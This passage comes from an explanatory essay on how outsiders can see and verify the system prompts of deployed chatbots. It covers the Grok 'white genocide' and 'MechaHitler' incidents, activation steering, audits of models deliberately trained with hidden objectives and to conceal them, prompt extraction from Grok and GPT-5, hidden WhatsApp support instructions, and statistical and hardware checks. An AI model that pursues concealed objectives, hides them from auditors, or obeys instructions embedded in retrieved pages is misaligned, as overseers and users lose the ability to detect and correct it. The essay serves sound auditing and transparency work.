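If Willison was right, the harmless line "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" in the prompt was part of the cause. The association between xAI and Musk, and the tendency to act on it, came from training. An engineer at xAI could have tested this explanation by removing the company's name from the prompt and repeating the question, but users of the chat service could not edit that line.

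xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", it said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line telling Grok that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in the prompt two days earlier had said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", so xAI apparently regarded the prompt as a temporary place for the repair. Outsiders could not investigate much further. At the time, The Decoder reported, xAI had not released the technical document in which other companies describe a model's training data and methods.

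The company corrected a related fault at the same time. When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme from its antisemitic posts earlier that month, in which it had called itself "MechaHitler", and answered with that name. An engineer with the full input could have traced this answer to the search results, but they would not have shown her why the model searched for a surname instead of replying that it had none.

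### Settings, filters and changes inside the model

Some controls on a model's answers need not appear in the text at all. The effort setting in Claude Code was one. Another is the temperature. The model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature T:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over j of exp(z_j / T)`

Suppose the camping shop's bot gives "60" a probability of 0.95 and "30" a probability of 0.05 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "60" rises to more than 0.99. At 2, it falls to about 0.81, so the bot would give almost one customer in five the correct refund period, "30", even though the input is the same.

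*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that described a reward for even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. In their own setup, the model almost always replied with an even number, but this did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public service. They attribute the difference to sensitivity to the sampling settings. Tiny numerical differences in the computation could also change the result. The researchers present this as a toy experiment with brittle results, but it shows that two people can send the same text to the same model and reach opposite conclusions about it.

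Some settings do appear as text, but where developers can't see them. Willison quotes text that another user reportedly extracted from GPT-5's hidden prompt. It set the desired "oververbosity" to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10 and included the unexplained line "Juice: 64". He thought the leak was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

A provider can also change the model behind a product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it removed the popular GPT-4o, and many users found the new model flat, according to Mint's *Explained*. A user who pasted in an old prompt would have sent the same words to a different model. Software can also choose a model for each request, so one chat may contain answers from several models.

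After the model has finished, a separate program may block or shorten its answer. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, for its system prompt, and the model sometimes began to output parts of it and then stopped. Willison first attributed this to a protective mechanism, but later added that it might be a fault in how the website displayed the text. To tell these explanations apart, an engineer would have to compare the model's raw output with what appeared on the screen.

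Engineers can even alter the model's calculations while it runs. The vectors that each layer computes for the tokens are its activations, and steering means adding another vector to them. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, the new activation h′ is:

`h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖`

where h is the original activation, Δ is the direction of the change and α is its strength. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed its activations at a single token, in a direction meant to replace rabbits with mice, and at sufficient strength "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd. A log of the inputs would have been identical with and without steering.

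### What can activations add to the record?

Researchers are building tools that describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested such models on questions whose answers were absent from the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder does not need a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, a second turns the explanation back into an activation, and training favours explanations that make the reconstruction accurate. The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one such chat, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user's only obvious cue, the word "vodka".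 Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

These tools have serious limits. The autoencoder often invents details about the input, and this did not become less common as training went on. Researchers can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't directly check a claim about what the model represented internally, so they look for themes that recur across several tokens and seek confirmation by other methods. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to explain a single activation, so explaining every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report extensions that reduce false claims and handle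 long transcripts better, but they also found that extended training can worsen results on some auditing tests. Oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) discusses. An auditor also can't rely on an oracle to indicate when it is uncertain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct, and reports the same problem in oracles whose activations the researchers had steered.

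### Searching for a trained objective

The goblins were an accident, but a developer could also deliberately train an objective into a model and keep it out of every prompt. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained such a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model.

The model's objective was to please reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a preference against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. A user might notice chocolate in an odd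 recipe, but an auditor had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access helps, and people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Later researchers therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which they can run many times with different tools.

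*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) tested an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to stick to its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to success.

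Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with a different agent, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when agents had no access to the training data, those with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, and those without it won less than 3%, even with other tools for inspecting the model. The improvement is substantial, but the agents with the autoencoder still failed in at least 85% of runs. The grading may have helped them a little, because the researchers had added a rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals.

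Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched data from the later stages, where they expected to find the cause, and missed the documents about the fictitious study.

Sheshadri and colleagues widened the comparison to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. Every model had a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4 from Nexus Research and gave no sign of the behaviour. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table shows some of the success rates:

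| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3 |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Many replies with a forced opening | 51.6 |
| Many messages written by the model in the user's role | 53.2 |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0 |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They use a second model to write many varied inputs, run the model with the hidden behaviour on all of them and return the results. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and none of the tools for inspecting or steering activations helped. But when the agent had the model write messages in the user's role, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed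 this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Tools that work on activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had then been penalised in training for confessing. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

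## Who gets to see the prompts of deployed systems?

Most people who use a deployed system never see its prompt. Whether they can see it depends on the company, the product and how they access the model. Looking inside a model or searching its training data usually requires help from the company that made it. Prompts ought to be easier to share, since anyone can understand them.

### What the chat companies publish

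In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared how open eight companies were about their system prompts. Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chat products. For the other six (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud), the institute recorded "no transparency on system prompts for frontier systems". Meta and DeepSeek let people download the weights of some models, but the weights do not include the system prompts that the companies use in their own chat services.

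Anthropic has published its prompts since August 2024. The *System Prompts* page in its documentation lists 29 dated texts for 17 models, the earliest from 12 July 2024 and the latest, for Claude Opus 5, from 24 July 2026. Readers can use the page to follow changes in policy. *Who Controls the Conversation?* notes that the prompts at first permitted some creative writing with sexual or violent themes, but within months prohibited graphic examples. In November 2025 Anthropic added a passage saying that Claude need not apologise to people who insult it. Willison had a coding agent split the page into separate files so that he could compare versions line by line.

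The archive covers only Claude's website and phone apps, and it leaves out tool descriptions. That is a large omission, since tool material made up most of the extra text in the leaked Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined.

Anthropic also says that updates to these prompts do not apply to its API (application programming interface), the service that developers' software uses to send text to a model. A firm that builds a support bot on Claude therefore can't use the archive to find out what the model receives in its product. It is also unclear from Anthropic's statement whether the company adds any other text to API calls.

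Since the Claude 4.6 generation, each model has had only one entry in the archive. Anthropic says this is because each model ID now refers to a single fixed snapshot. But a snapshot normally fixes the weights, and a company can edit a prompt without changing them, so it is unclear how the archive would show a later edit.

### The incident that opened Grok's prompts

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and for a few hours the bot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that the change had violated its policies and bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI also did not explain how an unauthorised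 person had such extensive access, or why nobody noticed at first.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. (The Future of Life Institute dates that incident to February 2024, but Engadget's article implies 2025.) *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* reports that when Grok later expressed doubt that the Nazis had killed six million Jews, the company attributed that answer to the May change too. Outsiders could not have tested that explanation without the altered prompt.

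xAI promised three remedies in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing prompts without review, and it would have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The second measure addresses the fault most directly, since a person who bypasses internal review can also leave the public copy unchanged. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) called xAI the first frontier company to make such prompts public, although Anthropic had done so nine months earlier.

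For a while the repository was more informative than Anthropic's archive in one respect. By November 2025 it held the prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts. It also held the text that xAI placed before developers' instructions in API calls. Its history recorded each edit to the published files. On 9 July 2025, during the scandal over Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI deleted a line telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line, and on 15 July it changed the prompt again.

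xAI then stopped updating the Grok prompts it published on GitHub. In September 2026, the page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update, though the company had updated three other repositories, including its coding agent's, on 10 September 2026. The prompts in use probably changed during those ten months, since xAI had previously edited them three times in one week.

This probably explains an apparent conflict between sources. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because anyone could still download xAI's prompt files. But those files were already five months old, and Claude was the only current chatbot whose maker had published an up-to-date prompt.

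### Coding tools are more open

Some companies that keep their chat prompts secret publish the instructions of their coding agents. OpenAI does this with Codex, which is how the public learned of the ban on goblins. The published code also shows text that is missing from the opening system prompt because the software adds it later in a run. In April 2026 OpenAI gave Codex a feature that keeps it working until it judges a goal complete or uses up its token budget. Willison found in the code that the feature consisted mainly of two prompts, which the program adds automatically at the end of a turn.

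Mistral, a French company, released its coding agent Vibe as open-source software in December 2025, with the most important prompts in separate text files. xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, is also public. When Willison compared these tools that December, Anthropic was doing the reverse of OpenAI, publishing its chat prompts but keeping the code of Claude Code closed.

Keeping the prompt secret probably has less value for a coding agent. The program runs on the customer's computer and assembles much of the model's input there, and the customers are programmers who like to inspect and modify their tools. But open code shows only what that program sends, and the provider's servers can add or remove text before the model runs.

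### What developers may not see

Developers who call a model through an API write their own system prompt, but they may still not see the model's full input. In August 2025, Willison found evidence of this with GPT-5. He sent the model only the words "current date", and it returned the correct date, which it could not have learned in training. He then repeated the request with the system prompt "speak french". The model gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced whatever supplied the date.

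Those two tests are good evidence that OpenAI was adding at least the date, but the rest of the hidden text is less certain. The unconfirmed text with the "oververbosity" setting came from another user, Tommy Hughes. It began with the date and told the model that it was an assistant accessed through an API and that software might need to process its output. Willison found it credible partly because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about the setting, it answered about 3 out of 10, which matches Hughes's text. The match is weak support, since a model with no such instruction might well describe itself as fairly concise.

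Willison also presumed that the hidden instructions outranked the developer's. Under the instructions in Hughes's text, however, the model was to treat the answer-length setting as a default and defer to anything the developer or user required. If the text is genuine, a developer could get longer answers by asking for them, but she might not know why her bot had been so brief.

Even the date can matter in debugging. Suppose the order database had returned the day of purchase instead of "45 days ago", and the engineer at the software firm replays the tent conversation a month later. She sends exactly the same text, but the hidden date has moved on, so the model may now conclude that the customer bought the tent 75 days ago and give a different answer, although nothing in her records has changed.

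Willison called for official documentation and wrote that a hidden prompt would bother him much less if he knew its contents. The Model Spec's general remark about inserted system messages makes such a prompt more plausible but does not confirm the wording Hughes reported. xAI published the equivalent prompts for Grok in its repository, which shows that a provider can release such text.

### How long are real system prompts?

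Outsiders regularly recover hidden prompts and post them online. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes one of the main collections, maintained by the Icelandic hobbyist Ásgeir Thor Johnson, and notes that readers can use the collection's history to follow changes over time. For companies that don't publish their prompts, such collections are the closest thing to an archive, although readers usually can't verify the texts.

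RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul about these instructions. The prompts Johnson recovered ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot, according to in.gr's *Οδηγίες συστήματος*, a Greek report on the article. At 250 words a minute, the longest would take an hour and 48 minutes to read. Some of the rules are narrow. For example, Claude must never reproduce song lyrics, and ChatGPT must avoid stock phrases such as "The short answer".

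in.gr also reports that most of the instructions deal with the chatbot's personality or company policy, whereas Patsakis and colleagues found that most of the words in their collection concerned tools and protocols. Both can be true, because a rule about tone may take one line while the description of a single tool fills a page.

Companies differ widely in how much they write. A Claude prompt that Johnson recovered in May 2025 had 16,739 words, while the one for OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT had 2,218, according to *Claude's System Prompt* (2025). Prompts for a single purpose are usually much shorter. *Who Controls the Conversation?* assembled 1,309 prompts in July 2025, with these average lengths:

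| Where the prompts came from | Number of prompts | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published archive | 9 | 11,714 |
| xAI's repository | 4 | 3,212 |
| Microsoft's templates for developers | 17 | 616 |
| Published code from the US Veterans Administration | 2 | 641 |
| Five public collections of recovered and open-source prompts | 170 | about 11,600 |
| Custom GPTs, chatbots that people set up for one task | 1,107 | 2,841 |

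The average custom GPT had fewer than 500 words of instructions, at roughly six characters per English word including spaces. The figure for the five collections combines groups whose averages ranged from 4,782 to 19,345 characters.

Even a long system prompt may be only a small part of what a company has written to shape a model. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document about the model's values and conduct, and released the full text in January 2026. Willison noted that it has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

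### Reasons for keeping prompts secret

Companies have a commercial reason to keep prompts secret, because a prompt can contain much of the work that went into a product. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it, from instructions it wrote with teachers and other specialists. A competitor with the text could quickly copy the feature. However, secrecy offers limited protection. Willison got what he believed was the study mode prompt from ChatGPT itself, and a competitor could presumably have done the same.

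The security argument for hiding prompts is that they may help an attacker. Jornal 24 Horas' *Prompt leaking* (2026) reports that OWASP, a software security foundation, listed prompt leaking among its ten main risks for generative AI applications in 2025, and warns that a leak can expose passwords or customer data. But developers can keep passwords out of prompts, and if hidden prompts often become public, they would be unwise to rely on secrecy to protect anything that could do serious damage.

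Manipulation by ordinary users is a stronger objection to publishing prompts. Suppose the camping shop's bot is instructed to offer a 10% voucher to customers who threaten to shop elsewhere. If the shop published that rule, many more customers would make the threat. People who know the exact wording of a safety rule may also find it easier to write a request that gets around it. The shop could still show the full prompt to an auditor in confidence, or publish everything except the voucher rule and say that it had left something out. Anthropic has published its chat prompts for two years, which suggests that it considers the risk acceptable for those prompts.

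Some companies also encourage their customers to keep prompts secret. *Who Controls the Conversation?* cites Microsoft workshop material that advises developers to have their chatbots decline requests for the system prompt because it is "confidential and permanent". xAI's Igor Babuschkin, however, wrote in a post he later deleted that the company did not protect its prompts because "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

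A case from October 2026 gives that view some support. Redact, a privacy company, found instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in the code of the service's public help pages, where ordinary visitors could not see them. РБК-Украина's *Скандальный слив кода* puts the total at 102 hidden blocks on about 80 of 545 pages. One section was headed "What not to say". Instructions on the page about deleting an account told the chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. Another block told it not to cite or interpret privacy laws, even when the user had raised them.

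Many of the other instructions were simple and directed people to official support channels, according to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026). Meta, which owns WhatsApp, removed the text after the magazine Wired asked about it. A spokesman blamed a technical error for the exposure and said the company wanted its support chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice.

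That is a reasonable defence of the ban on interpreting laws, which a chatbot could easily get wrong, but not of the instruction about regulators, because telling a customer that a regulator exists is not legal advice. The reports show what Meta wanted the chatbot to do, but not whether it followed the instruction. Users who asked about their privacy rights had no ordinary way to know about the instruction.

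Publishing the chatbot's system prompt might not have revealed any of this. The blocks were in the help pages, so the software may have given them to the model along with the page that matched the user's question. A company could then truthfully publish a short, harmless system prompt while putting more sensitive instructions in the retrieved documents. The spokesman also did not say whether other companies' chatbots had read the hidden text while it was exposed. Those chatbots should treat commands on a web page only as information, but one that obeyed them might have withheld the same advice from its own users.

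### What users want to know

*Who Controls the Conversation?* also contains a survey of users, which Neumann, Pi and Singh presented at a conference on human–computer interaction in April 2026. They sorted their 1,309 prompts into seven topics, such as the chatbot's role, its safety rules and its tools. They showed participants real examples for each topic and asked what they would want to see and control. Of the 109 participants in the results, 43% already knew that system prompts existed and another 45% had suspected it.

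When asked whether they wanted transparency about system prompts, 68% of participants said they definitely did, 21% said it depended on the situation and 11% said no. Those who chose "it depends" often mentioned medical, legal or financial advice, or cases where the chatbot had refused an innocent request. One participant wrote that for routine or low-risk uses, "seeing prompts isn't usually necessary".

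Some 73% of participants accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 57% that it could help people misuse a system, and 40% that it could give people material for political attacks. Participants had much less sympathy for companies' worries about their brands or legal liability. Most still wanted transparency, and on average they chose about five personal reasons for it and fewer than two against. The most common reasons for it were being able to trust the system and learning what it could and could not do.

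Participants most often wanted disclosure when they first used a system (60%), after an update (55%) and whenever they opened the settings (55%). They could choose several moments, and picked 3.4 on average. What they wanted to see also varied with the moment. The complete prompt was the most popular choice for the settings page, at 47%, while 39% preferred a summary at the start of a new chat. Anthropic's archive meets the wish for the complete prompt reasonably well, but it is in the technical documentation, where few users are likely to look.

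About 79% of participants also wanted to influence the system prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely, and several said they lacked the skill. Participants preferred to set a few preferences or choose from ready-made options.

The sample was small and experienced, with 91% using AI at least weekly, so the percentages may not hold for the general public. Asking for a complete prompt in a questionnaire also takes much less effort than reading 27,000 words before using a system. Counting how many people open a published prompt, and how far they read, would give better evidence of demand.

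When participants could ask for information on particular topics, however, they chose compliance and the quality of responses about 20% of the time each. They chose deployment and operation, the topic that includes tools, less than 8% of the time, the lowest share of the seven. So the material missing from Anthropic's archive belongs to the topic these users chose least often. An engineer would probably rank the topics differently, because if a bot looked up the wrong order, the tool descriptions would be among the first things she needed to read.

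## How can an outsider check that a disclosed prompt is the one in use?

On 8 July 2025 the Grok bot on X posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation. xAI had been publishing the bot's system prompt since the "white genocide" incident in May, so people searched the published text for the cause. They found one plausible line, but xAI later blamed three other lines, at least one of which had never appeared in the published files.

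### Sixteen hours of old instructions

xAI had updated the published prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. According to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false offensive things on X*, one new line told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that the posts appeared to stem from this update, and xAI deleted the line as the scandal grew. Blaming the update was a reasonable guess, because the line was new and resembled the posts in tone.

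xAI gave a different explanation late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the statement, which traces the fault to code upstream of the bot that xAI had updated at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a set of discarded instructions to the bot's input. A copy of the full statement on the website *groks instructies* lists 11 of them. Several are mundane, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update.

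xAI engineers ran ablations to find which instructions mattered, and named three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third told Grok to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat what the post already contained. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones.

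In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison observed that the line about offending people was absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. He blamed the company's practice of publishing prompts by hand and suggested updating the public files automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help with ordinary edits, but if the old instructions came from other code, a script that copied only the prompt file would have missed them.

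### Could a few lines have been enough?

Solomon Messing, a New York University professor who used to work at Twitter, argued in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely than a system prompt to be the main cause of Grok's Nazi rhetoric. He compared relying on one line alone to prevent such rhetoric to attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. A careful developer, he said, would train the model not to produce hate speech or run a separate program to catch it.

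Messing was objecting to the line on political incorrectness, before xAI published its explanation. His objection also applies to the 11 restored instructions, because none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. Experts in a CNN report carried by KVIA also pointed to Grok's training data and to reinforcement learning.

xAI's statement described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. But on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to keep Grok from both political extremes with the system prompt, and that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces his post.

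Both explanations can be right. If the hateful replies stopped when engineers removed the three lines, the lines helped cause them in that system. The same lines might not have had that effect on a model with better training. A researcher could test this by adding all 11 instructions to several other models and giving them the same threads. Repeating xAI's ablations would be harder, because the statement gives no details of the runs and, as PBS reports, the company replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

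### Four conditions for a trustworthy disclosure

An outsider can rely on a disclosed prompt only if it is authentic, complete, current and dated.

An authentic disclosure gives the exact text that the system used. Even xAI's statement may fall slightly short of this, because the copy on *groks instructies* quotes one instruction in two ways. The instruction begins "You tell like it is" in the full list and "You tell it like it is" among the three that xAI blamed. The difference hardly changes the meaning, and the person who copied the statement may have introduced it.

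A complete disclosure includes every instruction that reaches the model, no matter which part of the software adds it. The published Grok prompt may have been accurate word for word on 8 July but still omitted the instructions that mattered.

To stay current, a disclosure has to change when the running system changes. xAI's July statement was more informative than its repository, but the company published it three days after switching the bot off.

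Dates allow a reader to match a disclosed prompt to a particular answer. A calendar day is too coarse for this incident, since a prompt marked "8 July" could be from before, during or after the fault. Each entry needs start and end times with a time zone, and the names of the model and product that used the prompt.

### Why an accurate template can be incomplete

Companies often store a prompt as a template, a text with gaps that software fills in for each call. xAI's public files include some. Willison (2025) links to an edit of one called "grok4_system_turn_prompt_v8.j2", whose ending is the usual one for Jinja, a common template language. The software firm that built the camping shop's bot might publish this:

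`You are the support assistant for {shop}. Today is {date}. {campaign_text} Answer policy questions only from these pages: {pages}`

The names in curly brackets are variables. Even if every word of the template is authentic, the firm could set `campaign_text` to "Suggest an exchange before you discuss a refund". A reader of the template would learn that a campaign text exists, but not that it discourages refunds. The old returns page would also be inserted through a variable, `pages`.

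Templates can also contain conditions, such as one that adds a paragraph only for customers in France. With ten independent yes-or-no conditions, one template can produce 1,024 different prompts before the software fills in names or dates.

A company can't publish every filled-in prompt, because some contain customers' personal data. It can publish the template with its conditions, list the permitted values of each variable and say who may change them. For a disputed answer, it can give the customer or an auditor the filled-in prompt from that chat.

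### Testing behaviour against a known prompt

*Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) introduces a statistical test for developers who suspect that someone has copied their system prompt. An outsider can use the same test to compare a live service with a disclosed prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains the procedure and adapts it to detect political or religious changes in a chatbot.

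The auditor chooses n questions and asks the service each of them k times. She then asks a copy of the same model, running with the disclosed prompt, the same questions k times each. An embedding model converts every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. She averages the vectors in each set, which gives μ₁ and μ₂, and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction:

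`s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)`

Identical directions give a similarity of 1. Two sets from the same prompt will usually fall slightly short of that, so the auditor needs to know how low s could fall by chance. For each question, she shuffles the 2k answers, divides them into two new groups of k and calculates the similarity again. She repeats this many times:

`p-value = shuffles with similarity of s or less / all shuffles`

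The null hypothesis is that the service and the copy produce answers with the same probabilities. If that is true, swapping answers between the two should make no systematic difference, and the real similarity should be typical of the shuffled ones. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, the p-value is 0.012, and the auditor would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% significance level.

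Kröger and Barkett simulated a company that secretly edits its system prompt. They wrote neutral prompts and versions with an added belief, and left some pairs unchanged to measure false alarms:

| Change to the system prompt | Model | Changes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 4 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 4 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
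| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 0 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's prompt | Grok 4 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Altogether, the test missed 10 of 454 changes (2.2%) and raised 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged cases (2.6%). The conspiracy results are the most impressive, because those prompts told the model not to mention its belief and the questions were about politics in general. All 37 Grok tests used the same edited prompt, so they show only that the method reliably detects that one edit. Kröger and Barkett could not test the altered prompt from Grok's May incident because xAI had never released it.

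A low p-value is evidence that the service differs from the copy. A high p-value is not evidence that they match, because the test may have used too few answers to detect a difference, so its formal output is "Insufficient evidence". A company that wants credit for passing should first let the auditor plant a few realistic changes to show that the test can detect them.

A detected difference may not come from the prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) lists compressed weights, further training and a replaced model as other possible causes, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) includes system prompt edits as one of several kinds of change. The test can also detect trivial edits. Kröger and Barkett note that in Levin and colleagues' experiments, even typing errors in the system prompt produced detectable shifts.

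The method assumes that the auditor can run the same model with the disclosed prompt and nothing else, which is difficult if the provider inserts hidden text into API calls. It also assumes that the settings match, as does *Model Equality Testing* (2024), an earlier method for checking which model a service is running. The auditor has to keep the company from recognising her questions, because otherwise it could answer them with the disclosed prompt and use another for everyone else.

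A daily test could plausibly have detected the change to Grok on 8 July, because instructions about links, jokes and repetition would affect many ordinary replies. A weekly test could easily have missed the change, which lasted 16 hours. But at 5% significance, daily testing would raise about 18 false alarms a year for a service that never changed.

### Signing the prompt in secure hardware

Attestation can provide evidence about a single answer. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the operating system can't read or modify. The hardware can sign a statement about the software it is running, and anyone with the manufacturer's public certificate can check the signature.

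The statement identifies software and text by their hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Adding one word, as in changing "You tell like it is" to "You tell it like it is", would give a completely different hash.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design that ties a fixed system prompt to an answer. Combined with the standard procedure for attesting software, it works roughly like this:

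1. The hardware loads the program that will run the model and records its hash, m.
2. The program calculates the hash of the weights, H(θ), and of the system prompt, H(π).
3. The auditor sends a question x and a nonce, a random number that she uses only once, so that the company can't send her an old statement.
4. The program puts the system prompt and the question into the model, which produces the answer y.
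5. The hardware signs the hashes and the nonce with a key that the company cannot extract:

   `σ = Sign(m, H(θ), H(π), H(x), H(y), nonce)`

6. The auditor checks the signature. She also hashes the disclosed prompt, her question and the answer, and compares these hashes and those of the approved program and weights with the signed ones.

If everything matches, the approved program processed the disclosed prompt and produced this answer. Template variables complicate the comparison because a prompt that includes the date has a new hash every day. The program could sign separate hashes for the template and the variables, and the company could reveal the variables only to people entitled to see them.

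In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a working system on Amazon's secure hardware and used it for a Telegram bot. Users could ask the bot for a signed proof covering its guardrail, a program that screens an agent's actions or answers. Verification detected all 210 alterations the researchers made to the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the answer. Generating and screening answers took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and the secure server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

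However, this design keeps the developer's system prompt secret, so users can verify that the guardrail ran but not what the developer told the agent. The bot also called GPT-5.1 through an external API, so the signature could not cover any text the model's provider added after receiving the request.

Companies are starting to sell products that could support attestation of prompts. 0G (2026), which runs a network for AI computing, announced in March that its live service signs every response inside secure hardware. In September, Cohere added such hardware to Model Vault, its service for businesses. Kerner (2026) reports that Cohere also plans to release the serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a shared format for signed records of which software ran and which policies applied. However, a signed response identifies the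 system prompt only if the signed data include the prompt's hash.

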